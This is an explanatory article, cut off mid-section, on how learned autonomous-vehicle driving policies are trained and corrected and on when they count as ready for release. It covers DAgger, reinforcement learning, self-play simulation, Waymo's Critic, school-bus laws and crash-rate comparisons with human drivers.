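# When has a learned driving policy been adjusted enough? The "right situation" problem in autonomous vehicles

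## How a driving policy is trained, and the three points at which adjustment could stop

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that senses its surroundings and steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver. The best-known operator is Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and by August 2026 had logged more than 200 million miles that way. In its early years, Waymo used many separate models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light had turned green, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). It has since merged them into fewer, larger models, and much of the car's behavior now comes from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote.

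Training of this kind has no natural end. Engineers find a fault, change the data or the goal of the training, retrain, test, put the new version on the road, and find the next fault. At some point somebody must still decide that the driving is good enough for the situations the car will meet. (The "right situation" problem is a label of convenience for that question, not an established term in the field.)

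Engineers adjust the driving policy, the learned function that turns what the car senses into what it does next. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists camera images, laser and radar readings, the car's own motion, maps and the intended route among the possible inputs. The output may be a steering and throttle command, but most research systems now produce a trajectory, a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. An advantage of a trajectory is that a second program can inspect it before the car follows it. Waymo runs such a program on board to check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

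### Learning from drivers and learning from rewards

Developers train a policy in two main ways, and usually combine them. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded human driving. The simplest version compares each position the policy plans with the human driver's corresponding position, and adjusts the policy to reduce the total distance between them. This is easy to do because human driving logs are plentiful.

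A policy trained on recordings of human driving sees few examples of how to get back into its lane, because careful drivers rarely drift half out of it. Once the policy makes a small error, it enters situations it has hardly seen, makes a larger error there, and may end up off its route or in a collision. Developers respond by adding artificially disturbed examples from which the policy can learn to recover. The recorded path the policy learns to copy is also "not a universal optimum", as Guan and colleagues put it, because it is what one driver did on one occasion, and another path might have been just as good or better.

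In reinforcement learning, the policy drives, usually in simulation, and a reward function scores its driving instead of comparing it with a recorded answer. The function might add points for progress and deduct them for harsh braking or a collision. If r_t is the reward at moment t, training searches for the policy with the highest average value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T over many simulated drives. In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Laura Major (2025), chief executive of Motional, another robotaxi developer, describes a curriculum that mixes both methods and runs to billions of simulated miles. She also reports that the mix matters more than the volume. Too many examples of other drivers behaving unexpectedly make the policy overly conservative, while an error in the other direction produces a car that drives smoothly and assertively but lacks the caution it needs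 to avoid a crash.

The easiest way to test a trained policy is to replay a recorded drive and measure how far the policy's plan departs from what the human did. But the other cars in a recording do not react, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens the exercise to stepping into a video replay. In a closed-loop test, the policy's own actions determine what it meets next. For example, if the car brakes for a vehicle cutting in, the simulated traffic behind it has to brake too. A closed-loop test can therefore show whether a policy recovers from its own mistakes, which replay cannot. However, simulated streets differ from real ones, results vary by chance from run to run, and the simulations need a lot of computing power.

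### One turn of the correction loop

The correction loop is the repeated cycle of driving, finding faults, changing the data or the objective, retraining and testing. Motional's *Technically Speaking* (2021) describes one cycle for a pedestrian who steps out from between two parked cars. Engineers search the fleet's driving logs for cases where the car handled such a pedestrian badly. If the car failed to detect the pedestrian, human annotators label the scene, and it joins the training data for detection. If the car detected the pedestrian but mispredicted their movement, a high-quality perception system running outside the vehicle generates the labels automatically. Once enough examples have accumulated, the engineers retrain the models and run them in simulation. The models can go back to the vehicles if performance has improved on both a dedicated set of pedestrian scenes and the overall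 set. The engineers check the overall set because a fix for hidden pedestrians may cause a regression, a behaviour that was right in an earlier version and is wrong in a later one.

Waymo has automated more of this. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an inner loop that trains the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and an outer loop that starts with driving logs from the road. In the outer loop, a model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in the logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives, trains the policy on them, and tests the retrained policy in simulation, where the Critic checks the fix. The new version goes to the cars only after a separate safety process has found no unreasonable risk.

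The Critic has to work from some idea of good driving. Waymo has tuned it to catch faults ranging from collisions and traffic offences to uncomfortable braking, and presents it as a safeguard against a policy "grading its own homework". The safeguard is only partial, because Waymo builds the policy, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so an error in how that model interprets a situation could in principle affect all three. Both companies are describing how their process is meant to work, and neither gives figures for how often a correction fails.

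Release is the decision to put a given version of the software on public roads. It always applies to an operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which a system has approval. (The standards call this the "operational design domain".) For instance, according to a Waymo filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expanded domain on 21 November 2025 that added parts of Northern and Southern California, including San Diego and Sacramento. The same policy can therefore be allowed to drive in one city but not another.

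### A stopped school bus

A driverless car comes upon a school bus at the side of the road with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This example is hypothetical, though it has real counterparts, and it looks like the easiest kind of case because the law covers it expressly. *Reducing the Illegal Passing of School Buses*, guidance from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that the signal means students are getting on or off and motorists should stop.

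*State Laws on School Bus Passing* (Wright, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the statutes of 54 US jurisdictions as they stood in April 2022. All of them require a car approaching a stopped school bus from behind to stop. For oncoming cars, the rule depends on the road. Where nothing divides the two directions, 42 jurisdictions always require oncoming traffic to stop and 12 do so only on narrower roads, such as two-lane roads in Washington State. Where something does divide them, 40 require no stop from oncoming traffic. States also differ on what counts as a division. A centre turn lane exempts oncoming drivers from stopping in Georgia but not in Texas, where the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* provides that a left turn lane alone does not create separate roadways. The same scene therefore requires opposite behaviour in the two states. The review is also inconsistent on Florida,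 where oncoming drivers must stop on divided roads according to its summary table but may continue according to its appendix.

The minimum distance at which a car must stop from a school bus varies by jurisdiction. It is 10 feet in Mississippi, 15 in the District of Columbia, 25 in New Hampshire and New Jersey, and 30 in Montana. The reviewers found no distance in the laws of Georgia or Delaware, and Texas requires only that the driver stop "before reaching the school bus". Where the law gives no distance, an engineer has to choose one to give the policy a target or score its attempts.

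Under the Texas statute, a driver stopped for the bus may proceed once the bus moves, the bus driver signals, or the flashing signal stops. If a parent on the kerb waves the car through, the law requires the car to wait because the parent is not on that list, although plenty of human drivers would go. If the bus driver waves, the car may go, provided it can tell who is waving and that the wave is for it. If the lights go out while a child is still in the road, the statute's condition is met, but the car should stay where it is.

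Developers must also choose how the car behaves as it approaches a school bus that is about to stop. A bus normally shows amber lights before the red ones. At that point, Nebraska requires drivers to slow to below 25 miles per hour and Montana requires them to slow to a speed reasonable for the conditions, while many other statutes impose no duty. Developers also can't simply copy what people do. A survey by the state directors of pupil transportation, cited by Wright and colleagues, estimated that there were over 43.5 million illegal passes in the 2022–23 school year. Recordings of ordinary traffic around school buses will include some of these, and a policy trained by imitation will learn from them unless someone removes them.

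### Three decisions to stop

The question "When is it finished?" can refer to three decisions about a self-driving car, and discussions of safety often treat them as one. Engineers may end a training run. They may stop revising the objective, meaning the examples and rewards that define what training aims at. Or the company may release a version to operate without a human driver.

The end of a training run is the easy stopping point to decide, because there is a numerical test for it. Engineers set aside scenarios that are not used in training, score the policy on them at intervals, and end the run when, say, ten checks in a row show no meaningful gain. Motional's test for sending models back to the cars is also numerical, since it compares scores before and after. Neither test shows whether the driving is acceptable. A policy can improve on every measure and still be bad, and one whose score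 has stopped rising has only reached the limit of what its objective, data and design allow.

The score cannot show whether the objective is right. Suppose the reward function deducts one point for each second of delay and 30 points for passing a school bus with its lights flashing, and the children take 45 seconds to board. The car loses 45 points by waiting and 30 by passing. Training that works perfectly will therefore produce a car that drives past the bus, and the score will still level off.

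An engineer who notices the problem will raise the penalty, but has to decide how high. Suppose low sun keeps the car from seeing the lights clearly, and it estimates the probability that they are flashing as p. With a penalty of P points, passing loses p × P points on average, and waiting still loses 45. The policy that maximises reward waits whenever p is greater than 45/P. At a penalty of 1,000, the car waits if it sees more than a 4.5 percent chance of flashing lights. At 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.45 percent, and the car will hold up traffic behind many buses that are merely parked. Choosing P means deciding how much needless waiting is worth one avoided pass. Further training cannot supply that figure, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable, since the engineer has changed how passes are scored. Someone has to make the same choice on a larger scale when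 deciding where the car should be between Major's overly conservative and overly assertive policies.

The decision to release depends on another quantity, the residual risk, which is what remains after all known corrections. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) requires this risk to be "acceptably low". In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, a paper by Waymo staff, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) likewise call the judgement of readiness "at its core, a risk assessment process". Simulation and road data can help to estimate the risk, but the standard for how much is acceptable has to come from outside the training process, as does the choice of whether to compare the policy with an average driver, an attentive driver or strict compliance with the traffic code.

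Waymo maintains that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals situations that simulation and supervised driving tend to obscure. The claim is plausible, though Waymo has an interest in making it because it has far more driverless miles than most of its rivals. If it is true, a developer must decide whether to release a driving policy before the most informative evidence exists.

The company keeps collecting faults and retraining the policy after release, so with each new version it has to decide again whether the policy has been adjusted enough. In June 2025 Waymo reported that there was "currently no consensus across the industry" on how a company should build the case that its system is ready, and it published its own criteria partly in the hope of shaping a consensus.

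There are five competing views on when a driving policy has been adjusted enough. Some engineers expect repeated correction to converge on acceptable driving by itself. Others would call a system good enough once it injures fewer people than the human drivers it replaces. A more demanding view requires the car to do in each situation what a competent driver would do, or what a written rule prescribes. Waymo and many safety engineers treat "enough" as a documented judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Some critics hold that certain failures, perhaps including driving past a stopped school bus, count against a system however good its averages are.

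## The view that repeated correction will converge

Engineers who expect repeated correction to produce good driving by itself can cite a theorem, some very large simulation experiments, and companies whose cars already learn from their own driving. Their case begins with the weakness of the simplest method, copying human drivers without correcting the policy afterward.

### How small errors compound

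Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much it can cost when a copying policy drifts away from its recordings. They divide a task such as a drive into T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and write J for the expected total. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy chooses differently from the expert it copies, averaged over the situations the expert meets. For a policy trained purely by copying,

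J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

One factor of T reflects the number of chances to make a mistake. The other reflects how long the effects of a mistake can last, since a policy in an unfamiliar situation may get every later decision wrong.

A policy that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute of driving, so T is 600. If its error rate, ε, is 1 in 10,000, it makes 0.06 mistakes per drive on average. If it recovers from each mistake immediately, the expected number of spoiled decisions is also 0.06, or Tε. If it never recovers, the number depends on when the mistakes happen. Mistakes spread evenly over the minute spoil about 300 decisions each, for an expected total of about 18. In the worst case, they all fall on the first decision, and a 6 percent chance of spoiling all 600 gives an expected total of 36, or T²ε. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the total with immediate recovery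 and quadruples the worst-case total.

Some problems reach the quadratic figure, but ordinary lane-keeping probably doesn't, because a car that is ten centimetres off its line can usually steer back. More recordings of the same kind do little to help a car that can't. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer in a kart-racing game by copying a human player on a track with open edges. The program kept falling off at about the same rate however many laps they added, because the laps were all alike and none contained a recovery. In a second game, their program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert it copied always jumped from some distance away, so the data never included a character already pressed against one.

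### DAgger

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects the expert's advice in the situations the learner reaches.

1. The expert drives. Engineers record each situation with the expert's action, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and goes wrong wherever it goes wrong.
3. The expert labels every situation the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
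4. Engineers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep whichever policy does best on a validation test.

Suppose the recordings show drivers braking for a school bus from 60 metres away, but the first policy brakes late and is still rolling 15 metres from the bus. No recording covers that situation. Under DAgger, the expert labels it "brake hard", and the next policy trains on that example. In the kart game, with one lap of new data per round, the program almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. A program trained with an earlier method, which blended successive policies, still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

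The proof that repeated correction works uses the average loss over many rounds. In each round, the current policy faces situations created by its own driving, and its loss measures how far its choices differ from the expert's. A learning method has "no regret" if its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. If the successive policies do that well on average, at least one of them must do that well in the situations it creates, which copying the expert does not guarantee.

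Let ε_N be the average loss of that best single policy over the situations from all N rounds. Let u be the most that one departure from the expert's choice can add to the cost of the rest of the drive, if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Given enough rounds, DAgger produces a policy for which

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + uTε_N + a constant,

where the constant does not grow with the length of the drive. With 600 decisions, a loss of 1 in 10,000 and u equal to 1, the middle term is 0.06.

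The bound has several conditions, and the most important for driving concerns u. It is small if the expert can recover within a few steps, as when a car has drifted half a metre out of its lane. But if a collision counts as a failure for every remaining decision, u can be as large as T, which brings the middle term back to 36 and makes the guarantee no better than the one for copying. Since u is a maximum over all the situations the policy reaches, one unrecoverable situation is enough to raise it.

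The theorem also assumes an expert who can label any situation, which for a human means judging thousands of times how to steer a car they are not driving. It further assumes a no-regret learning method. Ross and colleagues get this from a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, but a modern neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the proof does not carry over directly. Finally, with only a few drives per round, the general version of the proof requires on the order of T² rounds, or 360,000 for one minute of driving, although a tighter analysis might reduce this to the order of T. The kart needed fifteen rounds. The method may work far better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but the evidence for that comes from experiments like this one.

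### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Reinforcement learning needs no expert to label situations, only a reward. Its objective, the average total reward or expected return, is usually written

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, a paper by engineers at Motional, explain why this should reduce compounding error. The policy experiences the outcomes of its own actions, including a great many simulated collisions, and so learns what to do after a mistake. Guan and colleagues conclude from their survey that the method is most useful alongside imitation. A developer can train a policy on human recordings until it drives in a recognisably human way, and then fine-tune it by reward on situations that the recordings lack.

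The result depends on the simulated traffic as well as the reward. According to Tomov and colleagues, a policy trained among simple cars that react to it can learn to ignore the risk of being hit from behind, presumably because the cars behind it always brake. The same policy trained among replayed recordings, where no car brakes for it, may become too cautious about that risk.

When the average return stops rising, a very different policy may still score higher, because training can settle on a policy that any small change would make worse.

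Rare events also have little effect on an average return. Suppose a stopped school bus appears in one simulated drive in 100,000, and the policy drives past it every time, losing 1,000 points. The fault lowers the average return by 0.01 points per drive. If an ordinary drive earns 200 points and results vary by a few points from run to run, the curve looks equally flat with or without the fault. Engineers can address this by simulating school buses far more often than they appear on real roads, but this approach only works for dangers they have thought of.

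### Self-play

Much of the recent optimism comes from self-play, in which copies of the policy being trained also control the surrounding traffic. That traffic improves along with the policy, so training generates harder encounters "without manual design", in the words of *TerraZero* (2026), a paper on a newer driving simulator.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious demonstration, Apple's GIGAFLOW. It simulates up to 150 road users on each of eight artificial maps, which have 136 km of road in total and are randomly stretched, sheared and flipped. One network of six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user has a destination and its own weighting of the rewards, which cover reaching the goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs,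 and driving smoothly. Some therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. No road user can see another's weighting, so the policy has to cope with all of these behaviours. A full run covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the paper's figure of less than $5 per million km, a run costs under $8,000.

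Although the policy was trained without examples of human driving, it beat the best specialised systems on three standard tests, including Waymax, a simulator that uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the team judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a long simulation where every vehicle ran the same policy with its settings adjusted for safety, vehicles averaged over 3 million km between incidents. The paper compares this with a US average for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km. The comparison favours the policy, which drove among careful copies of itself, with less random disturbance than in training and without having to interpret camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about physical roads can't be made until there are methods for transferring the policy out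 of simulation.

The most interesting result for the convergence view is that some skills appeared only after very long training. In one test, an obstruction forces several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding but could not merge across several lanes. At 5 billion, some could merge, though cars in the leftmost lane usually failed. At 10 billion, those cars sometimes managed it, and at 100 billion every car got through. A harder test with three merging flows took a trillion steps. An engineer who had stopped at 10 billion steps, perhaps because ordinary driving had stopped improving, would have wrongly concluded that the method could not learn to merge reliably. Supporters of repeated correction can fairly answer many reports of a persistent fault by saying that training ended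 too early.

Their opponents can reply that nobody knows in advance which faults further correction will fix. The scores on all three tests eventually levelled off, and the team attributes most of the remaining errors to the tests. In CARLA, a widely used open simulator, 33 percent of the infractions came from gridlock caused by the simulator's own traffic, and another 20 percent from pedestrians or cyclists who dart into the road and do not react to the car's evasive manoeuvre. Scores can therefore also level off because the remaining failures come from flaws in the test, and the policy might still be improving, or failing, in ways the test does not measure.

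### Attempts to extend self-play in 2026

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system at the University of Tartu and trained it on a detailed map of their own city. On one set of CARLA routes, their two models scored 29 and 30, against 93 for GIGAFLOW. In Waymax, their better model collided in 2.2 percent of scenes, against 0.43 percent for GIGAFLOW. This is weak evidence against the method, because both Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Apple's and trained on much less driving. However, the Tartu model trained on 630 years of driving scored nearly the same as the one trained on 57. This suggests that a developer cannot rely on experience alone to close such a gap, though the two models also differed in design.

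The variety of roads seems to matter a great deal. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) varied the number of maps used for self-play and measured how often the policy caused a collision when driving among simulated cars that follow a standard formula for keeping their distance.

| Training maps | At-fault collisions | All collisions |
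|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 7.6% |

Up to 10,000 maps, both the at-fault rate and the total fall, as someone who believes in convergence would hope. Beyond that, the total keeps falling but the at-fault rate does not (its small rise could be chance). Whether training has reached a plateau therefore depends on which measure is used, and the at-fault rate has levelled off at a figure that would be unacceptable on a public road.

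The same experiments tested adding a small amount of human driving data to self-play. With 100 maps, half an hour of data cut at-fault collisions from 28.9 to 16.8 percent, while three hours cut them only to 21.8 percent. One reason to include human data is that self-play teaches a policy to coordinate with copies of itself. *SPACeR* (2025), a paper on keeping self-play close to human behaviour, warns that policies which maximise reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people.

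Self-play can also supply the expert that DAgger needs. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) adapt GIGAFLOW to train a "teacher" by reinforcement learning, giving it the exact position of everything in the simulation. A "student" that receives only simple rendered images then controls every vehicle, and the teacher computes the path it would have taken from each situation the students reach. No human expert is needed, and every vehicle in the scene yields training examples. The team then adapts the part of the student that processes images to real camera data.

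On HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator, the student's average driving score was 38.5, against 35.7 for a policy of the same design trained on human driving. The gain comes almost entirely from scenes of medium difficulty, where the scores were 51.9 and 34.6. On the scenes rated extreme, the student did worse, 21.6 against 32.5, and it completed only about half of its routes on average. Rowe and colleagues report that more self-play brings proportional gains, which gives the convergence view some support. However, the student is trained to match the teacher, so its training does not push it to correct the teacher's faults.

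### Waymo's driver, simulator and critic

Waymo applies the same ideas to cars on public roads. It first trains large teacher versions of its policy (the Driver), its simulator and its Critic. These are too big to run in a car or to process hundreds of millions of simulated miles, so Waymo then trains smaller students to reproduce what the teachers do. The model underlying the Driver, simulator and Critic has one component that combines camera, laser and radar data for fast reactions and another, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, the fast component may find room to pass, while the slower one can prompt the car to turn around or take another route.

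The simulator can take a recorded scene, change the weather or time of day from a text description, and generate camera and laser data to match. In principle, the inner training loop could turn one difficult encounter with a school bus into hundreds of variations, in rain, at dusk or in low sun.

The outer loop, which starts from faults on the road, resembles DAgger. The policy's own driving determines which situations enter the data, and corrected behaviour for those situations goes into the next round of training. It differs mainly in that Waymo generates the corrections, and only for situations the Critic flags, whereas in DAgger an expert labels every situation the policy encounters. If the Critic does not flag how the car passes a school bus, this loop will not correct that behaviour, however often it occurs.

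Waymo once trained its policy mainly on recordings of human drivers, but it now has far more driverless miles than recorded human ones. Waymo claims that simulation and supervised driving cannot replace those driverless miles, and the analysis of compounding error independently supports this. Driverless logs show the situations that the policy gets into and therefore has to handle, while human recordings show the situations that human drivers get into.

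### The fleet-learning argument

A broader version of this argument is that a large fleet will eventually meet everything that matters. Motional argues from object detection that, after a certain point, another thousand pictures of ordinary saloon cars barely improve the system, whereas one picture of a three-wheeled racing vehicle may improve it a lot. The company can search its driving logs for such cases whenever the cars collect data, so a larger fleet brings in more rare cases and speeds up correction.

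How much repeated correction reduces danger depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. An event that occurs once in a million miles would have happened about 200 times in Waymo's 200 million driverless miles, which is plenty to learn from. But suppose there are 1,000 kinds of dangerous event, each occurring once in a billion miles. The fleet would encounter one of them about every million miles, but after 200 million miles it would have encountered only about 180 of the 1,000 kinds. If engineers perfectly corrected the policy for those 180, and no correction helped with any other kind, the danger from such events would have fallen by about 18 percent.

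Optimists and sceptics disagree largely about that last condition. If a policy that learns to wait for a school bus also becomes better at waiting for a stopped tram with passengers stepping into the road, a few hundred corrections could deal with thousands of kinds of event. Large models trained on varied data might well generalise like this, and the jump in performance between 100 and 1,000 maps in the experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues suggests that policies learn things that carry over to new places. But a correction can also make a policy worse in other situations, and neither Waymo nor Motional reports how much an average correction improves driving in situations other than the one that prompted it.

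### What the guarantee covers

Ross and colleagues prove that repeated correction converges towards the best available policy for the stated objective on the situations sampled. Self-play has only experimental results here, with no comparable proof, and those results concern the rewards and simulated worlds its designers chose.

"Available" means achievable with the given network and inputs. The perception system on the car in Tartu does not distinguish between kinds of object, so Sisask and colleagues give their policy each object's size, position and movement but not its type. Such a policy could not learn to treat a stopped school bus differently from a stopped lorry of the same dimensions, however long it trained. In the theorem, ε_N would therefore never become small.

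The objective limits the result in the same way. The Tartu team gave no reward for yielding at stop lines, then tested 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59 percent of encounters the car on the main road yielded, even though the stop line requires the other car to do so. The cars had learned a workable way to avoid collisions, but nothing in their reward favoured the legal one.

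A small experiment from September 2026 illustrates the limit set by the situations sampled. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to copy the simulator's autopilot from 3.3 hours of driving, without DAgger or reinforcement learning. In Kieto's runs, the policy drove for hours on simulated roads, on both training routes and others, without a collision or human help. At 20 decisions a second, one hour is 72,000 decisions, so on these roads its errors evidently did not compound as the worst case allows. Kieto also saw it return to its lane after large deviations, but calls all these results observations because the runs followed no fixed set of routes and produced no systematic counts. The policy also had help that a real car would lack, since the simulator gave it the path of the lane ahead, calculated from its exact position.

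Kieto recorded the autopilot on roads with no other vehicles or pedestrians, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights and signs. Only 2 percent of the training examples involve any braking. The policy may already be nearly good enough for roads like these. Further rounds of correction on the same roads would not teach it to stop for a school bus, because no school bus would appear on them.

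## The view that fewer injuries than human drivers is enough

Some people would release a driving policy once it causes less harm overall than the human drivers it would replace, a condition called positive risk balance. They argue that if a robotaxi is held back, people will still travel with human drivers, who will go on injuring others at the usual rate. They think engineers can correct the policy's remaining faults while it is in service.

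Some crashes are worse than others, so the comparison needs weights. For each level of severity s, let a_s be the policy's crashes per million miles, h_s the human figure and w_s the harm such a crash does. The condition is then

Σ w_s a_s < Σ w_s h_s.

A policy can meet this standard even if it scrapes more bumpers than human drivers do, as long as it has sufficiently fewer serious crashes. It can also meet the standard while introducing a kind of crash that human drivers rarely have.

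A car that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds no injuries to the count. Someone who holds this view could also count illegal passes, but human drivers set a low standard for those. An estimated 43.5 million illegal passes in a school year, spread over the 3.2 trillion miles that Waymo cites for US driving in 2022, come to roughly 14 per million miles. A policy that illegally passed buses ten times per million miles would improve on that figure, although critics who object to averages on moral grounds would not accept it.

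### The argument from delay

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the US research organisation RAND, put numbers on the cost of waiting in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled US road deaths under 500 possible futures, which differed in how fast autonomous cars improve, how quickly people adopt them and how safe ordinary cars become. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios:

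| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of US miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves about 520,000 more lives, mostly by getting large numbers of much safer cars onto the road sooner. The first cars prevent few of those deaths. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that are 10 percent safer do 1 percent of the driving, they prevent about 37 deaths a year (37,000 × 0.01 × 0.10). Cars that are 90 percent safer and do 80 percent of the driving prevent about 26,600 a year.

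The argument therefore depends on early use speeding up both improvement and adoption. Kalra and Groves found that waiting did the least harm if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, a scenario they thought implausible. That scenario is more plausible now that self-play can teach a policy to merge in simulation, but a delay would still postpone adoption, however good the simulators became.

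Releasing the cars early saved more lives in the long run in every future they tried, and in the short run in most of them. However, they did not conclude that 10 percent was the right threshold. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes them as saying that it may be "too permissive given social expectations" and suggesting that a middle ground may save the most lives. Kalra worried that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry.

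This has already happened to individual companies. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), notes that Uber's programme shut down after a test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into the car's path. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a developer of autonomous vehicles, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

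Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames slow adoption on a double standard. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, cites research showing that nearly all drivers believe they are above average. He argues that people therefore compare a machine with an idealised version of themselves. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treated the dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but some sent requests for confirmation faster than remote staff could answer them, and stood at intersections with their hazard lights blinking. A city supervisor called for a hearing. Waymo reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin notes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers.

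Those 115 deaths are spread over nearly 9 billion miles, so one city's robotaxis would probably have gone a night without a death even with human drivers. The example also shows a weakness in the standard Slotkin defends, because engineers would want to correct a policy that blocks intersections in an emergency, and counting injuries does not reveal that fault. Waymo's record over hundreds of millions of miles is better evidence for his view.

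### The crash comparisons

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
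| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries where the benchmark predicts 58, and about 180 injury crashes where it predicts 1,020. Front-to-rear collisions are the largest remaining group, with 88 injury crashes against an expected 169. The policy may have limited ability to prevent these, since in the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, another vehicle hit the Waymo car 13 times and the Waymo car hit another vehicle twice.

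In September 2026 Waymo claimed on this basis that at least 841 people had avoided injury. That figure depends on the assumption that human drivers would otherwise have driven all of Waymo's miles. At 18 percent of the human rate, Waymo could drive more than five miles for each human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk to the roads however good the driving is.

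Teoh and colleagues made their own comparison for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report far more minor incidents to the federal government than people report to the police, so the researchers first made the two sets of crashes comparable. They removed duplicates from 1,692 federal records, which left 977 incidents, then dropped those that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or were not really crashes, which left 736. For each of these, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no prominent name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

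Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles come to 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it had only two crashes.

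Without the filtering, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, or 7.4 per million miles, and would have looked 83 percent worse than human drivers. The researchers' judgements were subjective, but they counted every "maybe" as a crash, which works against Waymo.

Neither comparison gives much evidence about deaths, the outcome Kalra and Groves modelled. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo could easily have had none by luck.

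### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision usually involves two human drivers, both of whom have crashed. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles would wrongly look worse than human drivers if it were compared with 1.9 instead of 3.3.

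According to a federal estimate, people do not report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68 to correct for under-reporting. Without this correction, the benchmark of 3.77 would be about 2.56, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

It also adjusts for where in each county its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 8 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they do four-fifths of their driving in the suburbs, they average 3.2. A robotaxi that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre is more fairly compared with 6.8, the rate human drivers would average with the same split.

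Waymo and the IIHS researchers made different choices about area, under-reporting and years, and arrived at very different human rates of injury crashes per million miles:

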